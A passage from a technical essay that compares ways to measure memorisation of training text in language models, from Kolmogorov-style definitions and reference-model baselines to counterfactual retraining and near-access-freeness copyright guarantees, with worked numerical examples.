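| Model | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125 million parameters | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million parameters | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
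| 1.5 billion parameters | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The law is accurate at both ends, but in the middle it overestimates the attack's score by about 4 points on the larger model and 9 on the smaller. Even the last row has only about 7 training tokens per parameter. Developers now commonly use 100 or more, and at that ratio the law predicts a score of 0.5. A cutoff on code length should therefore fail on a typical sequence in a typical modern model. It might still work on a text that the training data repeats many times, a case the law doesn't cover.

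### What the reference has read

Unlike the random-string experiment, the text experiment has no exact reference, so Morris and colleagues used models trained on the full dataset as the reference. They had drawn the smaller training sets from that dataset, so the reference had also trained on x. The definition allows this, but training the reference on x changes what the result means.

The table compares the two examples under different reference models, using only invented probabilities. The trained model is the same throughout, and needs 0.4 bits for 2 to the power 100 and 5 bits for the passage from the novel.

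| Reference | Bits it needs for 2^100 | Unintended memorisation | Bits it needs for the passage | Unintended memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: can't multiply, predicts English poorly | 103 | 103 | 300 | 295 |
| Capable, without access to either text | 4.7 | 4 | 150 | 145 |
| Capable, trained on both texts | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A weak reference counts generalisation as memorisation. It gives 103 bits of memorisation for the number whether the trained model has stored the digits or computes them each time, and it adds 150 bits for the passage just because the trained model is good at English. A reference with access to the passage leads to the opposite error. The trained model can still recite the passage almost perfectly, but its measured memorisation drops from 145 bits to 5 because the reference can recite it too.

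The much-quoted poem gets a low score with almost any reference model, because a large model trained on other web pages will have seen the poem in its training data too. The low score shows that other models can also predict the poem. That may help an investigator who is looking for private data and wants to exclude widely available text, but it doesn't show whether the weights contain the poem.

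The reference model's access to the training data probably matters little for the average FineWeb sequence. If a reference with 20 million parameters were trained on 10 million sequences, its full capacity of 72 million bits would come to about 7 bits a sequence, so subtracting its predictions couldn't hide much memorisation on average. But it could hide the memorisation of the few sequences that both models store in full.

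A reference model can also hide storage by predicting better than the model being tested. Morris and colleagues measured some of their models against a larger "oracle". Suppose a small model needs 4 bits a token on unseen text but only 2.9 on a 50-token passage that it has partly stored, which is 55 bits fewer than it would otherwise need for the passage. If the oracle needs 2.8 bits a token there without having stored anything, the estimate of the small model's memorisation is zero. This must explain some of the fall in measured memorisation on large FineWeb datasets, where Morris and colleagues note that the small models did worse than the oracle on average.

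Counterfactual memorisation gives a fairer baseline by retraining the model without the text, but a separate training run for every text takes a great deal of compute.

### Baselines that avoid a separate reference

In an artificial language, researchers can calculate the reference. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) does this with six-word strings from a vocabulary of 60 words. A model that gives every word equal probability needs 35.44 bits to encode a string, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.93, so perfect generalisation saves 14.51 bits. If a model needs only 15 bits for a training string, about 6 of the bits it saves can't have come from the grammar. The study also compares training strings with unseen grammatical ones, because a model that has only partly learned the grammar may have stored details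 of its training strings and still need more than 20.93 bits for each.

Unseen examples can also serve as the baseline when nobody knows the true distribution. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions and compared how many bits it saved on those answers and on 2,000 held-out ones. After supervised training, in which the model learns from the correct answers directly, the adapter saved 215 more bits on the training answers. Adapters trained on other additions showed a gap of 22 bits between the same two sets, so about 193 bits were specific to the training examples. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers, the figure was about 57 bits, although accuracy was about the same.

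The controls are the best part of this design because they detect any difference in difficulty between the two sets. But 193 bits over 2,000 answers averages less than a tenth of a bit per answer, and the method can't identify which answers the adapter stored.

Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data, each a random two-digit code that carries 6.6 bits. When a code appeared four times, supervised training stored an average of 5.4 bits of it. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so almost never earned a reward for one.

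#### Contextual memorisation

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) begins with two people who learn a German paragraph by heart, only one of whom speaks German. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, so reciting the paragraph involves less memorisation. Memorisation should therefore be measured against how well the same learner could have predicted the text without having seen it.

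They train a second copy of the model without x and record the lowest loss (average code length) it ever reaches on x. Contextual memorisation begins when the model that does train on x gets below that minimum:

contextual score = (lowest loss without x − current loss with x) / lowest loss without x

Ghosh and colleagues define counterfactual memorisation using the second copy's loss at the same point in training. This affects the score because the second copy eventually overfits to its other texts and gets worse at x. Suppose its loss on x falls to a low of 2.2 bits a token and then climbs back to 2.6, by which time the model trained with x has reached 1.1. The counterfactual score is (2.6 − 1.1)/2.6 = 0.58, while the contextual score, which uses the lowest loss, is (2.2 − 1.1)/2.2 = 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score never exceeds the counterfactual score and that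 contextual memorisation never begins earlier.

They tested this on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly using artificial languages. In the example they examine most closely, Mistral-7B memorised the most frequent of three strings first under a fixed loss threshold, but the order was reversed under the contextual measure. The frequent string shared more of its structure with other strings, so the model could predict it well without training on it and took longer to beat that baseline. More training data increased memorisation under the fixed threshold but reduced it under the contextual measure.

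The contextual baseline removes the problem of unequal ability because both copies have the same design. It also removes the problem of access because one copy never trains on x. However, it requires retraining. As a shortcut, Ghosh and colleagues use an unseen string of the same frequency in place of x. This works well in a language whose grammar they wrote, but a page of a novel has no obvious counterpart of equal difficulty. A later book by the same author might come close.

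#### Prior-aware memorisation

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses no second model. It splits a training text into a prefix p and a suffix s, and counts the text as memorised only if the model gives s a high probability after p and that probability is many times higher than the average probability of s after randomly chosen prefixes. A phrase that is likely after any prefix fails the second condition.

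They estimated the average from 5,000 random prefixes and set the required ratio for each model using suffixes known to be easy to predict. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that ordinary extraction would label memorised failed the test. In a public set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, around 40% failed.

To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times, each time leaving out one prefix–suffix pair. The prior-aware scores correlated at 0.71 with the resulting counterfactual scores, which makes the measure useful for ranking candidates for closer study, as they suggest. They also object that Morris and colleagues rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute. That objection applies to the definition but not to the estimator, which requires only two probabilities.

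The larger problem is that the test measures how closely a suffix is tied to its prefix, not whether the model has stored the suffix. If the prefix is "2 to the power 100 is" and the suffix is the 31 digits of the answer, a model that can multiply might give the digits a probability of 0.04 after this prefix and about 10^-31 after a random one. The digits easily meet both conditions, so the test classifies them as memorised even though the model calculated them.

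The subtraction can also fail in the other direction, giving a low score to text that relies on stored information. One of Tiwari and colleagues' low-scoring examples ends with the name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate special prosecutor. No general pattern of English would lead a model to that name, so the weights must contain it. The low score shows only that the model didn't need to train on this particular sentence to predict the name.

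## Telling learned structure from stored detail

Two models can save the same number of bits on a string while holding different kinds of information about it. For example, suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 100 ones in no particular order. A model that has learned how rare ones are assigns each position a 0.1 probability of being a one, and needs 469 bits to encode the string. A model that has stored the first 531 bits and treats the rest as coin tosses also needs 469. Both save 531 bits, but only the second model holds a copy of part of the string.

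A new string with 100 ones would reveal the difference, because the storing model would save nothing on it. An unintended-memorisation score would also reveal it if the reference model assigns ones a low probability. In the 1970s, Andrey Kolmogorov proposed distinguishing the two from the single string, without new data or a second model.

### Describing a text in two parts

A two-part description of a string x specifies a set S of strings that share some regularity, then gives the position of x in a list of that set. Its length is K(S) + log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, compare this to a record of the night sky, in which the law of gravity is the meaningful part and the particular settings of the observed bodies are accidental.

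For the 1,000-bit string, a natural set is all strings of that length with exactly 100 ones. The number of ones can take 1,001 values, so stating it takes about 10 bits. The set has about 2^464 members, so locating the string within it takes another 464 bits. The total of 474 bits is less than half the string's length. The whole reduction comes from the 10-bit count, which is the same for every string in the set.

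Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest set available at each price:

h(α) = the smallest log2 |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

The table shows some of the choices for this string, assuming that its length is known and that half of its ones fall in the first 500 positions.

| Set | Bits to specify the set | Bits to locate x in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
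| Those with 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Those with 100 ones that match x in the first 500 positions | 244 | 230 | 474 |
| x alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The first 10 bits used to describe the set shorten the description of x's position in it by 536 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one, because it records a detail of x. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set for which the two descriptions together are as short as K(x). Here it is the set of strings with 100 ones, so x contains 10 bits of structure and 464 bits of detail.

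The total length can't distinguish the last three rows of the table. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that keeps its training data in a lookup table. Encoding the data then takes no further bits, but the model has grown by exactly the number of bits saved, so the total is no shorter.

The split between structure and detail also depends on which sets are allowed. Suppose the shortest program for a novel is 770,000 bits long. A program can list a huge set of strings whose shortest programs are no longer than that. Specifying this set takes very few bits because it involves nothing about English, and locating the novel in it takes nearly 770,000. The total is about as short as possible, so the set qualifies as a sufficient statistic, and all of English grammar counts as accidental detail. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov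 Structure Functions*, shows that every string has a sufficient statistic with such a short description, except strings that carry a lot of information about which programs eventually halt, and argues that those strings don't occur in nature. A useful split therefore needs a restricted class of models, such as sets of strings with a given number of ones, or networks of a fixed design.

### Paying once or paying every time

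Across many texts, the two kinds of information require different numbers of bits. Elmoznino and colleagues explain this with a library of program code. Suppose a routine takes 400 bits to write out and 20 bits to call. Putting it in a library takes 420 bits instead of 400 if a program uses it once, but 440 instead of 800 if the program uses it twice.

The same applies to 1,000 strings that each contain 100 ones. A model needs about 10 bits, once, to learn how rare ones are, but it needs another 464 bits for every string it stores. This suggests testing a whole dataset by training models on increasingly large samples and measuring how the information in their weights grows. If it levels off, the models have learned a rule, but if it grows in proportion to the number of texts, they are storing the texts. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes small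 networks in these terms, with memorising taking more information as the training set grows and generalising taking a constant amount.

This test fails on repeated text. Suppose a poem takes 2,000 bits and appears on 5,000 web pages. Spelling it out each time takes 10 million bits, while storing it once and using a 30-bit pointer on each page takes 152,000. The shortest two-part description of the pages therefore puts the poem in the model, alongside the grammar, so the poem is both structure in the dataset and a stored copy. If a passage from a novel occurs only once, moving it into the model does not shorten the description. A network that has stored such a passage holds something that the shortest description does not need in its model.

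### Structure for an observer with limited time

Kolmogorov's split allows unlimited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit T. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to data from a source X, and draw samples, within T steps. They then choose the program that minimises

length of P + average of log2 [1 / P(X)]

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of X, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, what remains unpredictable to that observer.

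Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. That seems right for the 96,000-bit pseudorandom test text, which has a plain complexity of only 500 bits. But the theorem averages over random seeds. If X is one fixed string, the program P can contain its 128-bit seed, and the total falls back to about 500 bits. Epiplexity therefore solves the problem for a source of strings but not for a single string, which is usually all an investigator has.

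Sources with equally short programs can differ greatly in how their information splits between entropy and epiplexity, as an experiment with cellular automata shows. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which every cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30 they made no progress, which means high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and extracted a lot of structure.

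The amount of structure can also fall when the observer gets more time. In another experiment with rule 54, models that had to predict the final row directly extracted more structure as their computing budget grew, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Models that could write out the intermediate rows did worse on small budgets. Past a certain budget they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, most likely because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Much of what a network has learned may therefore replace computation that it doesn't have the budget to do.

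To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues record a model's loss on each new batch of data before training on it, and add up the excess over the final loss. If the excess averages 0.5 bits a token over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits. The estimate mostly leaves out stored copies, because storing a passage helps with later batches only if the passage recurs. A stored copy of a poem that does recur still counts as structure.

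Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another and relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model generates. It takes two to ten times as long, and its estimates are typically several times smaller. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure, so the rankings are more reliable than the numbers. Web text ranked above chess games, and chess games above small images, whose information was more than 99% random.

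They also derive that, for data that follows the usual scaling laws, epiplexity keeps growing with the number of tokens D, in proportion to D^(1−β), where β describes how quickly more data reduces the loss. If β is 0.3, ten times the data contains about five times the structure. The epiplexity of natural language may never plateau, so a test over a whole dataset has to distinguish growth slower than the data's from growth at the same rate. Even then, epiplexity describes a dataset and the best program for it, not what a particular trained model has stored.

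### Before and after grokking

A grokking network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right, so researchers can compare the same network while it relies on stored answers and after it has found the rule.

DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. Each operation has about 12,769 possible equations, and for addition and multiplication the networks trained on 20% of them, or 2,554. Storing the answers to those equations takes about 17,400 bits, while the rule for either operation fits in a line of code.

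Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because they contain a lot of randomness from initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified the weights first, by rounding them and replacing large matrices with simpler approximations. They kept a simplification only if it changed the loss by less than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with the standard program bzip2. The compressed size rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties that favour simpler weights) remained highly complex and never generalised.

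This is good evidence that learned rules and stored answers differ in description length inside real networks, but detecting the difference requires a strong enough compressor. Without the simplifying step, the compressed size barely changed during training, and with rounding alone, the rise and fall did not appear in some of the networks.

A network that has room to store its training set doesn't necessarily do so. Song and Ye counted how many passes through the data their small transformers took to learn modular division, and to memorise random labels with the same information content. Memorising was much slower when the labels filled more of a model's capacity. According to their fitted curve, a model takes about 3,100 passes to memorise labels that fill half of its capacity, but 37 if they fill a tenth.

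Smaller models with enough capacity to memorise the division problems generalised at once, because they found the rule before they could have stored the answers. As the models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising. Grokking began near the size at which both took equally long. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye extrapolated the curves and predicted that no model would grok consistently on primes above about 168. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

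Kataria (2026) reports in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* that the amount of data matters more than the size of the network. Across 384 configurations of a simpler kind of network, doubling the data made generalisation arrive about four times sooner, while doubling the width made it arrive only 1.2 times sooner. This fits the fact that a stored copy gets longer as data is added, while the rule stays the same length.

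Memorising can begin after a model has started to generalise. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, which used an artificial language, the code lengths of training strings and unseen grammatical strings fell together early in training. Later, in the larger models, the code lengths of training strings kept falling while those of unseen strings rose. An investigator therefore can't use how long a model has trained to tell which kind of information it holds.

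### Separating the two in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to locate learned structure and stored detail in different parts of the weights. Curvature describes how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change in a given direction. The loss on a memorised passage rises sharply in some direction, but that direction differs from passage to passage, so these directions look flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts depend on stay curved in the average. Like the test over a dataset, the method looks for the difference between what many texts share and what only a few use.

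They estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They split some of its weight matrices into components, ranked these by curvature, and deleted the flattest ones in three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They then tested the model on passages from its training data that it had been able to recite, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they hadn't used to tune the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, did nearly as well on the training passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

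The edit made ordinary text about 0.26 bits a token more expensive to encode. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

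The separation is only partial. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. Merullo and colleagues caution that flat directions may hold precise mechanisms for arithmetic that few texts use, so a component's flatness doesn't prove that it stores anything. A simpler edit that ignores curvature did about as well on the 7B model, but worse on the quotations in a smaller model.

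Failure to recite a passage exactly is also weak evidence that the model has lost the information. A single wrong token counts as failure, and Merullo and colleagues expect that memorised text could resurface after further training. Measuring the passages' code lengths before and after the edit would show how many of the stored bits the edit removed.

### Rare facts and the long tail

The edit damaged rare facts most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming each country's largest city barely changed. A chief executive's name is specific, arbitrary information, like the wording of a passage. But the same name applies in any sentence about who runs the company, so a model that uses it in a new sentence is generalising by the usual definition.

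Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that accurate models may have to memorise rare cases. Suppose a model trains on a million examples, and a tenth of all cases belong to 100,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 37% of those kinds will appear exactly once in training. A learner that ignores anything it has seen only once will discard its only example of kinds that make up 3.7% of future cases. It can't keep just the useful single examples, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from errors and oddities. Storing a fact that occurs once may well improve predictions about new data, even though it doesn't shorten the description of the training data.

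This is a good argument for storing short facts, but a much weaker one for storing pages of prose. A model can link a company to its chief executive with perhaps 20 bits, without storing the sentence in which the name appeared. In 2021, Gavin Brown, Feldman and colleagues went further by constructing prediction tasks on which any sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information irrelevant to the task. Their theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that predicting ordinary text is one of them.

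Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation. They measure memorisation with pairs of examples. A coin toss decides which example in each pair the model trains on, and the measure is how much the trained model reveals about the tosses to someone who has all the examples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard theorem limits the average gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data:

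gap ≤ √(2 × information revealed / number of pairs)

The theorem measures information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. With 10,000 pairs, a model that reveals 50 nats (72 bits) about the tosses has an average gap of at most 0.1. If it reveals every toss, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Earlier work found optimisation problems in which every accurate learner must memorise much of its training data, at least for some source of data. Sefidgaran and colleagues take such a learner, project its weights onto a random space with far fewer dimensions, round them, and map the result back. The new model doesn't memorise its training data, whatever the source, and its generalisation error is comparable to the original's.

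They define generalisation error as the gap between training and test performance, so a model that ignores its data has no gap. The long-tail argument is about accuracy, which can differ between models with comparable gaps. The problems they study are also convex, with a single basin of good solutions, unlike the training of a language model. In OLMo-2, deleting the flat components removed most of the recitation, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on factual questions answered from memory by 14% to 26%.

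## Comparing a model with one trained without the work

Most tests for stored text have to estimate how well a model would have predicted the text without training on it. One can measure this directly by training a second model in the same way on the same data with the text removed. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two models comes from that text.

### Averaging over many training runs

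Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, applied this comparison to image classifiers. Their memorisation score for a training image is the probability that a network labels the image correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same dataset without that image. If the two probabilities are 95% and 30%, the score is 0.65.

Training is partly random, so comparing one pair of networks gives a very noisy estimate. Measuring each of 50,000 images separately, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take around five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Each network served as a "with" case for the images it had trained on and a "without" case for the rest, so 2,000 to 4,000 networks were enough for a whole dataset.

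On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Leaving them out reduced accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen images. This supports Feldman's argument that accurate models have to memorise rare cases, though the difference is small. The result concerns the labels, which carry at most about ten bits each, and not the pictures.

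Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to whole documents:

counterfactual memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Researchers trained 400 small language models on each of three datasets. Each model saw a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. A document's score was the difference between the two groups' average accuracy on it, where accuracy is the share of tokens for which a model's top guess was correct. A news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Stock-option notices that a website had generated from a template scored below 0.04, because models could learn the template from other notices. The hardest documents also scored low, because even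 the models that trained on them hadn't learned them.

The share of correct guesses is a crude measure. If training on a passage raises a token's probability from 0.51 to 0.99, the model saves almost a full bit, but the score doesn't change because the token was already the top guess. Using the log probability of the whole text as the measure of performance avoids this and gives the score in bits:

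average log2 p(x) of models trained with x − average log2 p(x) of models trained without x

This version gives sensible scores for four of the five test texts. Capable models can repeat "34", and may be able to calculate 2 to the power 100, without having trained on either string, so both score near zero. If the passage from the novel takes 150 bits without training on it and 5 bits with it, it scores 145. The pseudorandom string, on which the definitions based on shortest programs failed, scores close to 96,000 bits if the models that trained on it have learned it, because training on other texts doesn't help a model predict it. The much-quoted poem is the exception, because a model trained without one copy still trains on thousands of others.

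The score describes a training procedure more than a particular model. It averages over many models that each trained on a quarter of the data, whereas an investigator usually has one model that trained on all of it. The method is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues' models had only about 112 million parameters, and training a large commercial model 400 times would cost too much for a single lawsuit. A developer who can afford only two or three runs needs each run to test many works at once.

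### A limit on every output

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the comparison into a guarantee that a developer could offer. For each protected work C, they assume a safe model, safe_C, that trained without access to C. It could be a model retrained on everything except C, a model trained on a small, carefully vetted dataset, or one trained only on material older than C. A model p has near access-freeness (NAF) with limit k if, for every prompt, every protected work C and every output y that p can produce,

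log2 [p(y) / safe_C(y)] ≤ k

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The inequality means that p never gives an output more than 2^k times the probability that the safe model gives it. Because this holds for each output separately, it also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs, such as all those similar enough to C to count as copies:

p(copy of C) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(copy of C)

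How much protection a given k provides depends on how improbable a copy is under the safe model. Suppose the safe model needs 150 bits to encode a 50-token passage. With k = 20, p prints that passage with a probability of at most 2^-130. With k = 140, the limit is 2^-10, or about one in a thousand, and with k = 150 or more there is no limit. A k of 150 would still be a very strong guarantee for a 5,000-bit page, but even k = 20 would allow the model to print a 30-bit slogan about one time in a thousand. Counting near copies also weakens the guarantee. If a million variants of the passage count as copies, the safe model may be up to a million times (20 bits) more likely to produce one of them.

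The guarantee does not prevent copying when the prompt contains the work. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in C, the safe model will print C as well. Its probability of copying is near one, so p can print C every time and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, and compare it to pasting a protected text into a word processor. However, the definition covers only one prompt at a time, and Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that models which satisfy it can still enable verbatim copying.

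Vyas and colleagues also define a much weaker version, which limits the average log ratio over the model's own outputs (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) instead of the largest. A model that prints a 150-bit passage 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model has a largest log ratio of about 143 bits, but an average of only 1.4 bits. To get a useful bound from the average, they have to assume that the log ratio is rarely far from it, and this model breaks that assumption 1% of the time.

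Both versions of NAF restrict what the model generates when run, not what its weights contain. Vyas and colleagues note that a network could encode its entire training set and still satisfy NAF, as long as it never generated anything too close to the protected works.

### One log ratio, three measures

Vyas and colleagues connect their definition to the derivation similarity of Scheffler and colleagues. Because −log2 p(y) is a description length, the cost of producing y without access to C minus the cost with access becomes

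log2 [p(y) / safe_C(y)]

Vyas and colleagues say that k corresponds to *empirical* derivation similarity, the score calculated from the programs the parties actually submit. The correspondence is close but not exact, because derivation similarity is the difference for one disputed work, whereas k is an upper limit on the difference for anything the model might output. The comparison between models also leaves out the length of both sets of weights, while Scheffler and colleagues count the full length of each program.

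The same ratio appears in the estimator for unintended memorisation, with a reference model in place of the safe one. The counterfactual score in bits is also an average of such ratios. The measures differ in what they compare and how they combine the results:

| Measure | Second model | Texts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual memorisation, in bits | Same design, trained without x | One training text x | Average over many training runs |
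| Unintended memorisation | A reference model for general knowledge, which may have trained on x | One text x | The ratio for one pair of models, with negative values set to zero |
| Near access-freeness | A safe model for each protected work | Every output, for every prompt | The largest ratio allowed |

The choice of reference model matters most when the work is well known. If the reference model has also trained on a passage, the comparison can miss the other model's memorisation of it, but such a reference would not qualify as a safe model for that passage under near access-freeness (NAF).

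Because k must cover every output, it can be large even when a model hasn't copied anything. Suppose p can multiply and needs 4.7 bits for 2 to the power 100, while a smaller safe model can't multiply and needs 103. The log ratio for the number is 98 bits, so k must be at least 98, even though the difference comes from skill. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) object in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that this makes NAF needlessly pessimistic. They add that a defendant who is free to choose the safe model, and has the money to train a better one, can claim a smaller k. That is a serious problem for any use in court, and derivation similarity has a similar one, since it favours the party with better programmers.

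### Building a model from two halves of the data

Retraining once for every protected work would be hopeless for a large dataset. Vyas and colleagues' construction needs only two training runs:

1. Split the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one of them.
2. Train a model q1 on one part and a model q2 on the other. For any protected work, at least one of these is a safe model.
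3. For each possible output y, take the smaller of q1(y) and q2(y).
4. Add up these minima over all outputs to get a total, Z, and divide each of them by Z so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The combined model is

p(y) = min{q1(y), q2(y)} / Z

Since the minimum can't exceed either probability, p(y) is at most q1(y)/Z and at most q2(y)/Z. The model therefore satisfies NAF with k = log2(1/Z). Z, the overlap between the two models, equals one minus their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities). If Z is 0.9, k is about 0.15 bits. If the two models have no outputs in common, Z is zero and no model can satisfy NAF for any finite k.

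Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two protected texts, C1 and C2, one in each part of the data. Each model prints its own text half the time, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution of harmless outputs:

| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Divided by Z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other outputs together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

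The combined model never prints C1 or C2, and every harmless output becomes twice as likely as it was under q1 or q2, so k is exactly 1 bit. In practice q2 would give C1 a tiny probability, such as 2^-150, so the combined model would print it with probability about 2^-149. Both texts are still stored, though, and anyone who obtained the weights of q1 could run it alone and get C1 half the time.

The split is the weak point, because it assumes the developer can find every copy and excerpt of a work and keep them on one side. If a work appears in at most m documents, splitting the data into m + 1 parts guarantees that at least one part lacks it.

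For long texts, nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every text the models could write. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, CP-k, which generates an output from any model p, such as one trained on all the data. It accepts the output if p's log ratio to each of the safe models is at most a threshold k, and otherwise tries again. Discarding outputs makes the remaining ones more likely, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the threshold:

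total limit = k + log2(1 / share of outputs accepted)

Accepting half the outputs adds one bit to the limit. A stricter threshold doesn't always give a stricter guarantee, because fewer outputs may pass. If k = 1 and only one output in a hundred passes, the limit is 7.6 bits. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they tried CP-k on a small next-word predictor trained on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. With a threshold of 1, most of the limits were still above 1.

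### Two proof-of-concept experiments

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs. They chose two images from outside the training set to stand for protected works and added enough copies of them to make up about 2% of the data. They then split the data into two halves, with the copies of each image in a different half. An image generator trained on all the data reproduced both images, while each generator trained on one half reproduced only the image in that half.

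With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the full model's outputs. The log ratios fell into two groups, and the high group contained exactly the outputs that closely matched a planted image. None of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy, whereas the unfiltered model would have produced about 70. Finding no copies is still consistent with a true copying rate of up to about 0.15%, so the samples alone are much weaker evidence than the mathematical bound.

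How strict a limit 501 bits is depends on what counts as a copy. Vyas and colleagues estimate that an exact CIFAR-10 image takes about 7,680 bits, so the probability that the filtered model outputs an exact copy of a planted image should be below 2^-7000. But a viewer would still recognise the image if its pixel values were slightly different. If about 500 bits were enough to specify a recognisable version, the bound would not rule out the model producing one. The researchers also had two known images to place in separate halves, which is far easier than sorting millions of overlapping works.

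Their language experiment used pairs of models trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. They applied the normalised minimum to each next token instead of to whole texts, which makes Z easy to calculate. For models with 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the 3.2 bits of uncertainty in a typical token. For models with 125 million parameters, the corresponding figures were 0.508 bits and 13%. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the models they came from, so the protection did not visibly reduce quality.

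If these averages held everywhere, 50 tokens would add 11 bits to k, while the safe model would need 160 bits to produce a particular 50-token passage, so copying would be practically impossible. Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation and say its assumptions won't strictly hold. The assumptions fail for passages that a model has stored.

Suppose q1 has memorised a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, while q2 hasn't seen it and gives each a probability of 1/8. The smaller probability for the correct token is 0.125, and the minima for all the other tokens add up to at most 0.01, their total under q1. After division by Z, the correct token has a probability of at least 0.125/0.135, or about 0.93. The combined model would therefore complete the passage at least about 2% of the time, although q2 alone would do so with a probability of 2^-150. On this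 passage k is about 3 bits per token, not 0.228, but a few such passages hardly change an average over ordinary web text. The results reported for the language experiment are only averages of k and prediction quality, so they give no evidence about whether the combined model reproduces memorised passages.

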